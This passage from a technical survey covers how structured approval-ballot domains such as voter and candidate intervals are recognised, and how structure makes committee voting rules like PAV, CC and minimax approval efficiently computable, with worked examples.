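For VEI and CEI there is a way to avoid the tree. Baharav and colleagues use the fact that along a VEI order, each candidate's approval changes at most once. Define the distance between two voters as the number of candidates on which their ballots differ. Moving away from a voter in one direction along the line, this distance can only grow or stay the same, and it stays the same only between identical ballots. This gives a test in four steps:

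1. Pick any voter.
2. Find the voter farthest from the first one. If the profile is VEI, this voter's ballot belongs at an end of the line.
3. Sort all voters by their distance from that end.
4. Check whether each candidate's approvers now come first or last.

Suppose the ballots are v1 {a, b, d}, v2 {b, c}, v3 {a, d} and v4 {b, d}. Starting from v1, the distances to v2, v3 and v4 are 3, 1 and 1, so v2 is at an end. From v2, the distances to v4, v1 and v3 are 2, 3 and 4. Sorting gives:

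| | v2 | v4 | v1 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is extremal, so the profile is VEI. If the profile weren't VEI, the sorting would still produce an order, but the last step would fail. No other order needs checking, because a VEI order is unique up to reversal and swaps of identical ballots. The test uses only counting and sorting, and again runs in O(*mn*) time. Swapping rows and columns gives the test for CEI. With full rankings instead of ballots, counting the pairs of candidates that two voters rank differently gives a fast test for single-crossing preferences.

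The test also works for the single-switch condition, which is CEI with the freedom to reword issues. One can reword the issues so that the first voter rejects them all, and then test for CEI. This is enough because, if an order of issues satisfies the condition, moving the first issue to the end and reversing its wording preserves it. A voter who supported a stretch at the start now supports one issue fewer there, and a voter who supported a stretch at the end now supports one more. Repeating this move eventually produces an arrangement in which the first voter rejects every issue.

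### Small patterns that rule a structure out

Another way to describe a domain is to list the small matrices that its profiles may not contain. A profile contains such a forbidden pattern if deleting some candidates and voters, and reordering the rest, leaves exactly that matrix. The simplest case is the single-sided domain SVEI, where every candidate's approvers come first in the same order. Terzopoulou and colleagues, drawing on a result by Ryser from 1957, give one forbidden pattern:

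| | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |

A valid order of the voters places each candidate's approvers before everyone else. No such order exists if some voter v approves x but not y while another voter w approves y but not x, because v must come before w for x and after w for y. If no two voters conflict in this way, then of any two candidates' approver sets, one contains the other. Sorting the voters from most to fewest approvals then gives a valid order.

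For PART, the forbidden pattern has two voters who agree on one candidate and disagree on another:

| | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 |

Without this pattern, any two ballots that share a candidate are identical, so the ballots split the candidates into separate groups. The characterisation also requires every row and every column to contain a 1. No list of forbidden patterns could replace that condition. Deleting voters or candidates never creates a forbidden pattern, so any domain described by such a list must be hereditary, which is Elkind and colleagues' term for a domain whose profiles stay in it after any such deletion. PART isn't hereditary, because the ballots {a} and {b} form a partition profile, but deleting the second voter leaves b without an approver.

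### Tucker's list for voter intervals

Suppose a fifth voter who approves a and d joins the example with five candidates. These candidates stand at opposite ends of the only valid order, so the profile is no longer CI. The five ballots {a, c}, {c, e}, {b, e}, {b, d} and {a, d} form a ring, where each shares one candidate with the next. Removing any voter or candidate turns the ring into a chain that fits on a line, so no smaller part of the profile violates CI. The ring has the same form when rows and columns are swapped, so the profile violates VI as well.

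Rings can have any length from three up, so no finite list can characterise CI or VI. Alan Tucker found the complete infinite list in 1972. It has three families and two single matrices. Stated for VI, with one row per candidate, the smallest member of each family is:

| Family | Smallest member | General form |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 110 / 011 / 101 | Each voter in a ring shares a candidate with the next. |
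| Chain and a voter with two candidates | 1100 / 0110 / 1101 / 0111 | Neighbours in a chain share a candidate. An extra voter shares one candidate with everyone but the last in the chain, and another with everyone but the first. |
| Chain and a voter with one candidate | 1100 / 0110 / 0101 | Neighbours in a chain share a candidate. An extra voter shares one candidate with everyone but the two ends of the chain. |

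In both chain families, the shared candidates force the chain's voters to be consecutive and in chain order, so the extra voter must come before or after all of them. On either side, the extra voter and voters further along the chain approve a candidate that the nearest chain voter does not, so that candidate's approvers are not consecutive.

The two single matrices are 110000 / 001100 / 000011 / 010101 and 11000 / 11110 / 00110 / 10011. In the six-voter matrix, the first three rows each require a pair of voters to be adjacent, and the last row requires one voter from each pair to form a block of three. The middle voter of that block then has block members on both sides, so their partner cannot be next to them.

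Tucker also gave an equivalent condition that avoids the list. Draw a point for each voter and each candidate, and a line for each approval. Three voters form an asteroidal triple if one can walk along the lines from any of them to any other without touching a candidate that the third approves. A profile is VI exactly when no three voters form such a triple. (For CI, the same holds for three candidates.)

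A triple rules out VI. In any order of the voters, one of the three, say y, stands between the other two. A walk between those two must pass y's position, so two successive voters on the walk stand on either side of y and share a candidate. If each candidate's approvers are consecutive, y approves that candidate too, but the walk may not use any candidate y approves. The hard part of Tucker's theorem is the converse, that every profile without a triple has a valid order. In the smallest matrix with a chain and one candidate, the first, third and fourth voters form a triple, because each can reach the others through the second voter.

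A proof that a set of ballots is not VI can therefore be compact even though the list is infinite. It needs only three voters and three walks, although the walks may be long. Meidanis and colleagues extended the PQ-tree into the PQR-tree, which identifies possible obstructions when no valid order exists.

### Five patterns for extremal intervals

For VEI the list is finite. Terzopoulou and colleagues found five patterns, and the full version of the paper by Baharav and colleagues, *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025), shows that they come from just two by flipping rows, which means turning every approval of a candidate into a disapproval and the reverse. VEI allows this because approvers stand at one end of the line exactly when non-approvers stand at the other. Four of the patterns come from the matrix where each of three voters approves a different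 candidate:

| Rows flipped | Pattern |
|---|---|
| none | 100 / 010 / 001 |
| one | 011 / 010 / 001 |
| two | 011 / 101 / 001 |
| three | 011 / 101 / 110 |

For each of the three voters in any of the first four patterns, there is a candidate on which that voter differs from both others. The middle voter of three in a VEI order cannot differ from both others on the same candidate, so none of the three can be in the middle. The fifth pattern is 1100 / 1010, where four voters approve both candidates, only the first, only the second, and neither. Each candidate has two approvers, so a VEI order would require both candidates to split the four voters at the midpoint, but they split the voters into different pairs. Swapping the 0s and 1s in either row of this pattern only reorders its columns.

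The proof that no other pattern is necessary uses Tucker's list. The smallest ring in the list is itself one of the five patterns, 011 / 101 / 110, and all his other matrices contain another, 1100 / 1010. A profile that violates VI therefore contains one of the five. Terzopoulou and colleagues argue that if a profile satisfies VI but not VEI, flipping some of its rows must produce a violation of VI. The flipped profile then contains one of the patterns, and flipping the rows back gives another of the five.

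The theorem is correct, but its proof has a gap in the claim about flipping. The pattern 1100 / 1010 is not VEI, yet it satisfies VI whichever rows one flips, because any two sets of voters can each be made consecutive. Elkind and Lackner's reduction repairs the proof by placing a flipped copy of the whole matrix underneath the original. The doubled matrix satisfies VI exactly when the original is VEI. If the doubled matrix violates VI, it contains one of Tucker's matrices, and therefore 011 / 101 / 110 or 1100 / 1010. No two rows of these patterns are opposites of each other, so the rows belong to different candidates. Flipping back the rows from the lower half then gives one of the five patterns in the original matrix.

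### What a finite list is good for

If a structure has a finite list of forbidden submatrices, a few entries of the matrix are enough to prove that a profile lacks it. To prove that a profile is not VEI, one needs at most three voters and three candidates, or four voters and two candidates, which can be checked by hand.

The list also gives a slow polynomial-time test, which checks every submatrix of the relevant small sizes. With 100 candidates and 100 voters, there are about 45 billion such submatrices, while the sorting test goes through a matrix of only 10,000 entries a few times.

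Baharav and colleagues combine the two by using a fast yes-or-no test to find a forbidden pattern. Suppose a profile is not VEI, and divide the candidates into four groups of roughly equal size. A forbidden pattern involves at most three candidates, so at least one group is irrelevant to it. The algorithm tries deleting each group in turn until it finds one whose removal leaves a profile that still fails the test, then repeats the process on the remaining candidates. Each round removes about a quarter of the candidates, so the rounds get faster and the total time stays proportional to *mn*. The algorithm then does the same for the voters, using five groups, which leaves a tiny matrix that contains a pattern. They developed this method for the single-switch condition, whose forbidden patterns have size 3 × 4 or 4 × 3, and noted that it applies more widely.

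Structure defined by a forbidden pattern also rarely arises by chance in large elections. Baharav and colleagues note that the probability that a random matrix is single-switch tends to zero as the matrix grows, because a large random matrix almost certainly contains any given small matrix. The same argument applies to every domain with a forbidden pattern, including CI and VI. If a large real election is structured, random ballots are a very unlikely explanation.

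### Possibly single-crossing ballots

Possibly single-crossing (PSC) was the only open entry in the table of recognition results that Elkind and Lackner published in 2015. In a PSC order of the voters, for any candidates *a* and *b*, no voter who approves *b* but not *a* stands between two voters who approve *a* but not *b*.

Each such trio gives one "not between" condition. Deciding whether some order satisfies an arbitrary collection of these conditions is NP-hard, but Andrei Constantinescu and Roger Wattenhofer proved in *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* that the conditions that come from approval ballots are easier. Their algorithm turns each condition into a link: *i* comes before *j* exactly when *k* does. The links gather pairs of voters into groups, and deciding one pair settles its whole group. The following ring shows how this can fail:

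| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Voter v1 approves d but not b, while v2 and v3 approve b but not d, so v1 can't stand between v2 and v3. Comparing a with c shows that v1 can't stand between v3 and v4 either. The other three voters are therefore all on the same side of v1. By symmetry, the same is true of every voter, so all four would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two. In the algorithm, the contradiction appears as a group that contains both "v1 before v3" and "v3 before v1".

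If no group contradicts itself in this way, each group can still go in either of two directions, and some combinations of directions can produce a cycle, such as x before y, y before z, z before x. Finding a combination without a cycle is NP-hard for arbitrary conditions. For approval ballots, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that such a combination always exists unless a single group already contains a cycle.

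The proof shows that only three-voter cycles whose pairs come from three different groups matter. The groups then consist of all pairs between X and Y, between Y and Z, and between Z and X, where X, Y and Z are separate sets of voters. These cycles can be avoided by numbering the voters and directing each group from the set with the lowest-numbered voter to the other set. A cycle would need the lowest number in X to be smaller than the lowest in Y, the lowest in Y to be smaller than the lowest in Z, and the lowest in Z to be smaller than the lowest in X, which is impossible. One step of the proof uses a computer to check the cases.

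The same paper shows that no finite list of forbidden patterns characterizes PSC. The ring of four voters has a counterpart for every larger number of voters, and none of these rings is PSC, by the same argument about the ends of the line. Deleting any voter or candidate from such a ring leaves a chain, which is VI and therefore PSC. The list must then include every ring of four or more voters, but not the ring of three, which is PSC.

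Constantinescu and Wattenhofer later learned that V. L. Beresnev and A. I. Davydov had proposed a solution in 1979, in work on where to build plants. That paper exists only in Russian, and Russian-speaking experts seem to believe that steps are missing from its arguments. The 2023 algorithm handles ballots with two levels. If voters may sort candidates into any number of levels, recognition is NP-hard. With three levels, a key lemma fails, but Constantinescu and Wattenhofer found no profile on which the algorithm fails, and they left the question open.

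## Why does structure make winning committees easy to compute?

Under PAV, CC and MAV, the value of electing a candidate depends on who else is elected. When ballots overlap irregularly, this dependence can extend across the whole profile, but structured ballots keep it local. In the narrowest domains, so few committees are worth comparing that one can compare them by hand.

### Two nested chains

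One candidate dominates another if everyone who approves the second also approves the first, and the first has at least one more approver. If a committee contains the dominated candidate but not the dominating one, swapping them leaves every voter with at least as many approved members as before. The committee's score therefore does not fall under any Thiele rule. Its distance to each ballot does not grow, so the swap cannot make the committee worse under MAV either. Lassota and Sornat use this swap to prove that on every profile, structured or not, some best committee under a Thiele rule contains every candidate that dominates one of its members. If the weights strictly decrease, as in PAV, every best committee does.

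On many profiles few candidates dominate each other, so the theorem rules out little, but under VEI it rules out almost everything. If both end voters approve a candidate, every voter does, and if neither does, no voter does. Each remaining candidate's approvers form an unbroken block starting at the left or right end. Candidates whose blocks start at the left differ only in how far the blocks extend, so they form a chain in which each candidate's approvers include the next one's. Those whose blocks start at the right form another chain.

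Elkind and Lackner turned this into an algorithm for PAV and MAV. It elects the universally approved candidates first, ignores those without approvers unless seats are left over, and fills the other seats from the top of the two chains. Only the split between the chains is open. Take seven voters and seven candidates:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
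| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With four seats there are 35 possible committees. Candidate a takes one seat, and three remain for the chains b, c, d and e, f, g. That leaves four committees to compare:

| Seats for left and right chain | Committee | AV | PAV | MAV |
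|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | {a, b, c, d} | 20 | 11.83 | 6 |
| 2 and 1 | {a, b, c, e} | 19 | 12.17 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | {a, b, e, f} | 17 | 11.50 | 4 |
| 0 and 3 | {a, e, f, g} | 13 | 9.42 | 6 |

AV gives the left chain all three seats, and PAV gives it two. Under MAV, where the lower number wins, the two middle committees tie. Since c and d have the same approvers, d can replace c in the second committee. There are at most *k* + 1 splits to check, regardless of the number of candidates.

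A similar count works for weakly single-crossing profiles, where we only need to decide how many members to take from each of three blocks of candidates.

### Separate parties

In a partition profile, giving a seat to one group of candidates doesn't affect the voters of another group. If *p* voters approve a group, its first seat adds *p*·w<sub>1</sub> to the score, its second adds *p*·w<sub>2</sub>, and so on. These additions never increase within a group, so filling the seats one at a time with the largest addition available produces a winning committee. Elkind and Lackner state this for PAV, and the same argument works for every Thiele rule.

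Suppose three groups have 10, 6 and 3 voters, and there are four seats. Under PAV the first group's seats add 10, 5 and 3.33 to the score, the second group's add 6 and 3, and the third group's first seat adds 3. The four largest additions are 10, 6, 5 and 3.33, so the groups get three, one and no seats. This is the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide parliamentary seats among party lists. When ballots overlap, filling seats one at a time can miss the best committee, because a later choice can make an earlier one less valuable. Here the groups' ballots don't overlap, so only a later choice for the same group can do that.

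MAV needs a different calculation. Since a ballot's distance from the committee is |A<sub>i</sub>| + *k* − 2|W ∩ A<sub>i</sub>|, a voter with *b* approved candidates is within distance *t* exactly when the committee contains at least (*b* + *k* − *t*)/2 of them. One can try *t* = 0, 1, 2, … and stop at the first *t* for which every group has enough candidates to meet its minimum and the minimums add up to no more than *k*. Elkind and Lackner condense this test into a single inequality that leaves out the rounding and the sizes of the groups. With two groups of one candidate each and a single seat, the inequality accepts *t* = 1, which requires half a seat per group. Rounding each minimum up, and replacing negative ones with zero, gives the correct answer of 2. With groups of one and nine candidates and eight seats, the inequality accepts *t* = 5, which requires two members from the one-candidate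 group. The correct answer is 7.

### Counting members along the line

Under CEI, the ballots overlap and the candidates need not form chains, but each ballot is still an interval that includes the first or last candidate on the line. For a voter who approves the first *j* candidates, only the number of committee members among those *j* matters. If that number is ℓ, then a voter who approves everyone except the first *j* has *k* − ℓ approved members.

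This makes a dynamic program possible, meaning an algorithm that fills a table in which each entry follows from earlier ones. Write u(*p*) = w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>p</sub> for the score that a voter with *p* approved members contributes. Let L<sub>j</sub> be the number of voters who approve exactly the first *j* candidates, and R<sub>j</sub> the number who approve exactly the others. The table of Elkind and Lackner stores, up to a small change of indices, the highest score that the voters counted so far can reach if ℓ of the first *j* candidates are members:

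best(*j*, ℓ) = max{ best(*j* − 1, ℓ), best(*j* − 1, ℓ − 1) } + L<sub>j</sub>·u(ℓ) + R<sub>j</sub>·u(*k* − ℓ)

The first option in the brackets leaves candidate *j* out, and the second one elects them.

Take ten voters, of whom two approve {a}, one {a, b}, five {b, c, d} and two {d}. With PAV and two seats, the table is:

| Members so far | after a | after b | after c | after d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
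| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | 8.5 | 10.5 | – |
| 2 | – | 8.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

A dash marks a number of members that is impossible or leaves too few candidates for the remaining seats. The entry for one member after b can come from electing a and skipping b, with 7 points so far, or from skipping a and electing b, with 7.5. The algorithm keeps the better option and adds one point for the voter who approves {a, b}. It no longer needs to track a, because no later ballot distinguishes a from b. Tracing the final score of 10.5 back through the table gives the winning committee {b, d}.

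The table has about *m*·*k* entries, so the algorithm is fast even for large elections. For MAV, the same table works if it stores the largest distance instead of the sum. A voter who approves the first *j* candidates is at distance *j* + *k* − 2ℓ from the committee, and a voter who approves the others is at distance *m* − (*j* + *k* − 2ℓ).

### Remembering recent choices

Under CI a ballot can start and end anywhere, so a single count isn't enough. Whether a new member is a voter's first or third depends on exactly which nearby candidates are already on the committee. If no voter approves more than *s* candidates, though, nothing further back than *s* places can matter. Elkind and Lackner move along the candidates and store the best score for each combination of three things:

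- the current position *j*,
- the set of members among the last *s* candidates, and
- the number of members so far.

The running time is on the order of 2<sup>s</sup>·*n*·*m*, as long as there are no more seats than voters.

For VI, the algorithm moves along the voters instead. The table stores the highest score that the first *i* voters can reach, for each possible set of committee members on voter *i*'s ballot and each number of members so far. Because each candidate's approvers are consecutive, a candidate approved by voter *i* but not by voter *i* + 1 has no later approvers, so the algorithm can stop tracking that candidate. But it has to try every set of members that it might be dropping, which squares the exponential factor and gives a running time on the order of 2<sup>2s</sup>·*k*·*n*. The exponential factor is about a thousand for CI and a million for VI when ballots have at most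 10 candidates, and about a million for CI and a trillion for VI when they have at most 20.

Short ballots alone do not make winning committees easy to compute. PAV and CC stay NP-hard on general profiles even when every voter approves two candidates and every candidate has only three approvers.

Elkind and Lackner also treated profiles where ballots may be long but no candidate has more than *d* approvers. Under CI, at most *d* voters approve the current candidate, so the algorithm only needs to store how many committee members each of them has so far. This gives at most (*k* + 1)<sup>d</sup> cases per position, which is polynomial for each fixed *d*, though the exponent grows with *d*. Their theorem states the same kind of bound for VI, but the proof supports only a weaker one, because its table can have about (*k* + 1)<sup>d²</sup> cases per voter.

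### Rules that stop counting

Some rules need no limit on the ballots, because they give no weight to a voter's approved members beyond a fixed number. CC is the simplest of these rules. Suppose an algorithm moving along a CI order last elected b and now considers c. A voter who approves c and a member elected before b also approves b, who lies between them. Electing c therefore adds exactly the voters who approve c but not b, so the table only needs to store the last member and the number of members so far.

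In the earlier vote on tax rates, the ballots were {10%, 20%}, {20%, 30%}, {30%, 40%} and {40%}. Electing 20% gives the first two voters a member they approve. Electing 40% next does the same for the other two, so this committee of two covers everyone.

If the first *q* weights are positive and the rest are zero, the same method works with the last *q* members. Elkind and Lackner give running times on the order of *n*·*m*<sup>q+1</sup>·*k* for CI and *n*·*m*<sup>2q+1</sup>·*k* for VI. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann solved CC for single-peaked rankings in 2013. Elkind and Lackner's 2015 result applies to approval ballots, which are simpler than rankings, but it covers many more rules.

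The recurrence Elkind and Lackner give for VI can undercount. With ballots {x}, {x, y} and {y}, two seats and CC, electing x and y covers all three voters, but the recurrence gives a score of 2 because it cannot replace x with y in the table while the second voter still approves both. The theorem itself holds, and one can repair the algorithm by always storing the *q* members whose approvers extend furthest along the line, since these determine how many of the members already chosen, up to *q*, the next voter approves.

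PAV's weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … never become zero, so the table would have to store up to *k* members, which leads to the same *m*<sup>k</sup> cases as trying every committee. Elkind and Lackner conjectured in 2015 that PAV stays NP-hard under both CI and VI.

### Voting as a set of linear constraints

The conjecture was wrong for CI. *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters, 2016; conference version 2018) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for every Thiele rule on this domain. Peters wrote the election as an integer program instead of moving along the line. An integer program maximises a sum subject to linear constraints on variables that must be whole numbers.

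There is one variable y<sub>c</sub> for each candidate, equal to 1 if *c* is on the committee and 0 otherwise. Each voter *i* also has *k* variables x<sub>i,1</sub>, …, x<sub>i,k</sub>, where x<sub>i,ℓ</sub> = 1 means that *i* has at least ℓ approved members. The program is:

- maximise Σ<sub>i</sub> ( w<sub>1</sub>·x<sub>i,1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>·x<sub>i,2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>·x<sub>i,k</sub> )
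- subject to Σ<sub>c</sub> y<sub>c</sub> = *k*
- and x<sub>i,1</sub> + … + x<sub>i,k</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>c ∈ A<sub>i</sub></sub> y<sub>c</sub> for every voter *i*
- with every variable equal to 0 or 1.

The constraint for voter *i* allows as many of *i*'s variables to be 1 as the committee has members *i* approves. These need not be the first variables, but because the weights never increase, setting x<sub>i,1</sub>, x<sub>i,2</sub> and so on to 1 in order gives the highest possible score. With increasing weights such as 0, 1, the program could overstate a committee's score by counting a voter's second approved member without the first.

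In Peters's example, there are two seats, voter 1 approves {a, b, c} and voter 2 approves {c, d}. Under PAV, the committee {c, d} allows one of voter 1's variables and two of voter 2's to be 1, so its score is 1 + (1 + 1/2) = 2.5, the highest possible.

Solving integer programs is NP-hard in general. But if the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the result is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every committee is still a permitted solution, so the linear program's best score is at least as high as the best committee's. However, the solution with that score may include fractions of candidates.

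Suppose six voters cast the ballots {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {d, e}, {e, f} and {d, f}, and there are three seats. Electing half of each candidate fills the three seats and gives every voter one full representative in total, for a PAV score of 6. The best committees of whole candidates, such as {a, b, d}, score only 5.5. The first three ballots form a cycle, as do the last three, and the candidates in a cycle cannot be ordered on a line so that every ballot contains only consecutive candidates.

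### Why the fractions disappear

The feasible solutions of a linear program form a polyhedron, and at least one of its corners is optimal. At each corner, enough constraints hold with equality to determine every variable. We can therefore find the corner by solving a system with as many equations as variables. Cramer's rule gives each variable as one determinant divided by another. All coefficients and right-hand sides here are whole numbers, so both determinants are too, and a variable can be fractional only if the denominator, which is the determinant of the system, is not 1 or −1.

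A ring can produce a fractional solution. The coefficient matrix of the equations a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and a + c = 1 has determinant 2, and their only solution is a = b = c = 1/2.

A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Each corner is the unique solution of a system of equations, so that system's determinant must be −1 or 1, which gives the corner whole-number coordinates. Every variable in this program lies between 0 and 1, so each corner represents a committee and the voters' scores for it.

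CI makes the constraint matrix totally unimodular. The matrix has one row per constraint, so voters are rows and candidates are columns. With the candidates in CI order, each voter's 1s form a block, and they still do in any square submatrix, because deleting rows or columns does not break the blocks. Subtracting from each column of the submatrix the column to its left, starting at the right-hand end, leaves the determinant unchanged. A row such as 0 1 1 1 0 becomes 0 1 0 0 −1, with a 1 where the block starts and a −1 just after it ends. If the block reaches the last column, there is only the 1.

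The determinant of such a matrix is easy to find:

- If some row contains only zeros, the determinant is 0.
- If every row contains both a 1 and a −1, the columns add up to zero, so the determinant is 0 again.
- Otherwise some row has a single non-zero entry, 1 or −1. Deleting that row and the entry's column changes the determinant at most in sign, and one can repeat the argument on the smaller matrix.

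The result can only be −1, 0 or 1.

The full program has a few more rows and columns. For the example with two voters, moving all variables to one side gives this matrix:

| | x<sub>1,1</sub> | x<sub>1,2</sub> | x<sub>2,1</sub> | x<sub>2,2</sub> | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| committee size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| voter 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| voter 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

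The row for the committee size contains every candidate, which is also a block. (Under VI this row destroys total unimodularity. Manurangsi and Sornat found one way around this, and Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026) found another in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations*.) Each x column has a single non-zero entry, so one can remove it from any determinant as in the last case above. The limits 0 and 1 on the variables each add a row with a single non-zero entry, which one can remove in the same way.

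The linear program can still have fractional optimal solutions if several committees tie. In the example, {a, c} also scores 2.5, and so does a mixture of half of {a, c} and half of {c, d}. This mixture lies between two corners, so the computer must return an optimal corner to get a committee. It can always find one in polynomial time.

The argument covers all Thiele rules because total unimodularity is a property of the constraints, and the weights appear only in the objective. Avramidis and colleagues note that the argument works even if every voter has their own sequence of weights.

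Peters also applied the method to rankings. Under the ranking version of CC, a voter gives more points the higher they rank their favourite committee member. One can replace the ranking b–c–a–d with the ballots {b}, {b, c}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}, and award a point for each ballot that contains a committee member. If the rankings are single-peaked, all these ballots are blocks on the same line, and the linear program again returns a whole committee.

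### The solver does not need the order

Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix changes the determinants of its square submatrices at most in sign. A matrix that is totally unimodular in CI order is therefore totally unimodular in every order, so the computation does not need the candidate order used in the proof.

To use a dynamic program, one must first find the candidate order, for example with the PQ-tree test, and have another method ready for profiles that fail it. Peters pointed out that the integer program needs neither. Standard solvers begin by solving the linear program. If the ballots are CI, the solver gets a whole committee and stops. Otherwise it continues searching, which may take long but still ends with the correct committee.

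Peters mentions earlier experiments in which solvers were much faster on single-peaked elections than on random ones. The theorem guarantees polynomial running time for every CI profile, but the paper leaves open how the programs perform in practice. With *n* voters there are *n*·*k* + *m* variables, but voters with identical ballots can share theirs. On a line of 100 candidates, only 5,050 different non-empty ballots are possible, so even with a million CI voters, the program needs variables for at most 5,050 of them.

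### Minimax approval voting

Elkind and Lackner solved MAV only for the narrow domains and left CI and VI open. Liu and Guo (2016) settled both cases in *Parameterized Complexity of Winner Determination in Minimax Committee Elections*. Lackner and Skowron cite them for the result that MAV winners can be computed in polynomial time on either domain.

Total unimodularity gives a short explanation. Fix a distance *t*. As with partition profiles, a committee is within distance *t* of every ballot exactly when it contains at least (|A<sub>i</sub>| + *k* − *t*)/2 candidates, rounded up, from each ballot A<sub>i</sub>. The task is then to find the smallest set of candidates that meets all these minimums. If it has at most *k* members, anyone can fill the remaining seats, since extra members never lower a voter's count. If it has more than *k*, or if some ballot has fewer candidates than its minimum,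 no committee achieves distance *t*. Trying each *t* from 0 to *m* finds the winning committee.

The linear program for the smallest set has one constraint per voter and no constraint on the committee size. Its matrix is totally unimodular under CI, by the argument above, and also under VI, because swapping rows and columns does not change determinants. In the example with seven voters, *t* = 3 requires three of a, b, c and d for the first four voters and three of a, e, f and g for the last. That takes at least five members, one more than allowed. For *t* = 4, the three candidates a, b and e are enough, so the minimum is 4, as in the table.

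This shortcut doesn't work for PAV. Under MAV, once *t* is given, each voter needs a fixed minimum number of approved members, so a smaller set that meets the minimums is always at least as good. PAV weighs one voter's second approved member against another's first, so the calculation has to include the limit on the number of seats.

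## How was the case of voter intervals solved?

Peters had refuted Elkind and Lackner's hardness conjecture for CI but not for VI. The VI case remained open until April and May 2026, when two teams independently found polynomial-time algorithms for every Thiele rule under VI.

### One row too many

Take the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, which are VI but not CI. In Peters's program, the candidates' part of the constraint matrix is:

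| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| committee size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the three voter rows from the top row turns it into −2, 0, 0, 0. The determinant is therefore −2, so the matrix is not totally unimodular. Lassota and Sornat extend the example to larger elections. If each of *n* voters approves a and one candidate that no other voter approves, the determinant is 1 − *n*, which can be arbitrarily far from −1, 0 and 1.

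Without the top row the matrix is totally unimodular under VI, as in the program for MAV.

With the top row, the program has a fractional corner. For two seats, the equations a + b = 1, a + c = 1, a + d = 1 and a + b + c + d = 2 have only one solution, which elects half of each candidate. A fractional corner causes a problem only if it scores at least as much as every real committee. Under PAV, this one scores 3, while {a, b} scores 3.5. The determinant therefore means that Peters's guarantee no longer applies, but it does not prove that the program ever gives a wrong answer.

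### Partial answers

CC and MAV already had polynomial-time algorithms under VI, but Lackner and Skowron, as well as Elkind and colleagues, listed the question as open for PAV. As late as March 2026, Lassota and Sornat, who had made progress on two special cases, called it one of the central open questions in the area.

In one case, the profile is VI and no candidate has more than *d* approvers. Lassota and Sornat group the candidates by their last approver. Within a group, all approver intervals end at the same voter, so longer intervals contain shorter ones. Some optimal committee therefore takes the candidates with the longest intervals from each group, and the algorithm only has to decide how many to take from each.

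The algorithm moves along the voters, adding one group of candidates at a time. Only the last *d* voters can still gain approved members from the next group, so the algorithm only needs to record how many each of them has. The printed version records only the approvers of the current group, which can drop a voter who matters again later, and recording the last *d* voters fixes this. There are at most (*k* + 1)<sup>d</sup> combinations of counts, the kind of bound Elkind and Lackner had stated for VI without a sufficient proof. If no voter approves more than *s* candidates, *s* can replace *k* in the bound. The algorithm is then FPT for *s* and *d* together, although PAV stays NP-hard on general profiles even when both are small.

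The other case needs no order of the voters, but each candidate may have at most two approvers. Lassota and Sornat add a dummy voter with all weights zero, who approves every candidate that has only one approver. Each candidate then has exactly two approvers, so a committee of *k* members receives exactly 2*k* approvals, and the program can fix the total number of approvals instead of the number of members. Every variable then appears in only two constraints, with coefficient 1 or −1, and a known polynomial-time algorithm for generalised matching problems solves such programs. This method does not apply to the example above, because candidate *a* has three approvers.

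Both researchers then helped solve the general problem, in different teams. Krzysztof Sornat worked with Pasin Manurangsi of Google, and Alexandra Lassota with Dimitris Avramidis, Ulrike Schmidt-Kraepelin and Adrian Vetta.

### A price for every seat

Manurangsi and Sornat delete the troublesome row and charge a price λ for each committee member instead. The program then looks for the committee, of any size, that maximises

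score(W) − λ·|W|.

Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique, replaces the constraint on committee size with a penalty for each member. Under VI the remaining constraints are totally unimodular, so the linear program returns a committee with no fractional members for every penalty. If that committee has *k* members, it is the best of its size, because all committees of size *k* incur the same total penalty. If it has too many members, one raises the penalty, and if it has too few, one lowers it.

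With the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} under PAV, the best scores for one to four seats are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. If the penalty per seat is between 0.5 and 3, the best committee is {a}. If it is below 0.5, the best committee contains all four candidates. At exactly 0.5, the best committees of all four sizes tie and the solver may return any of them, so someone who wants two members may get a committee of the wrong size even with the right penalty.

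On other profiles, the right price may not exist. Consider the ballots {a, b}, {b}, {a, c}, {c}, {a, d} and {d} under CC:

| Seats | A best committee | Voters covered | Gain from the last seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | {a, b} | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | {b, c, d} | 6 | 2 |

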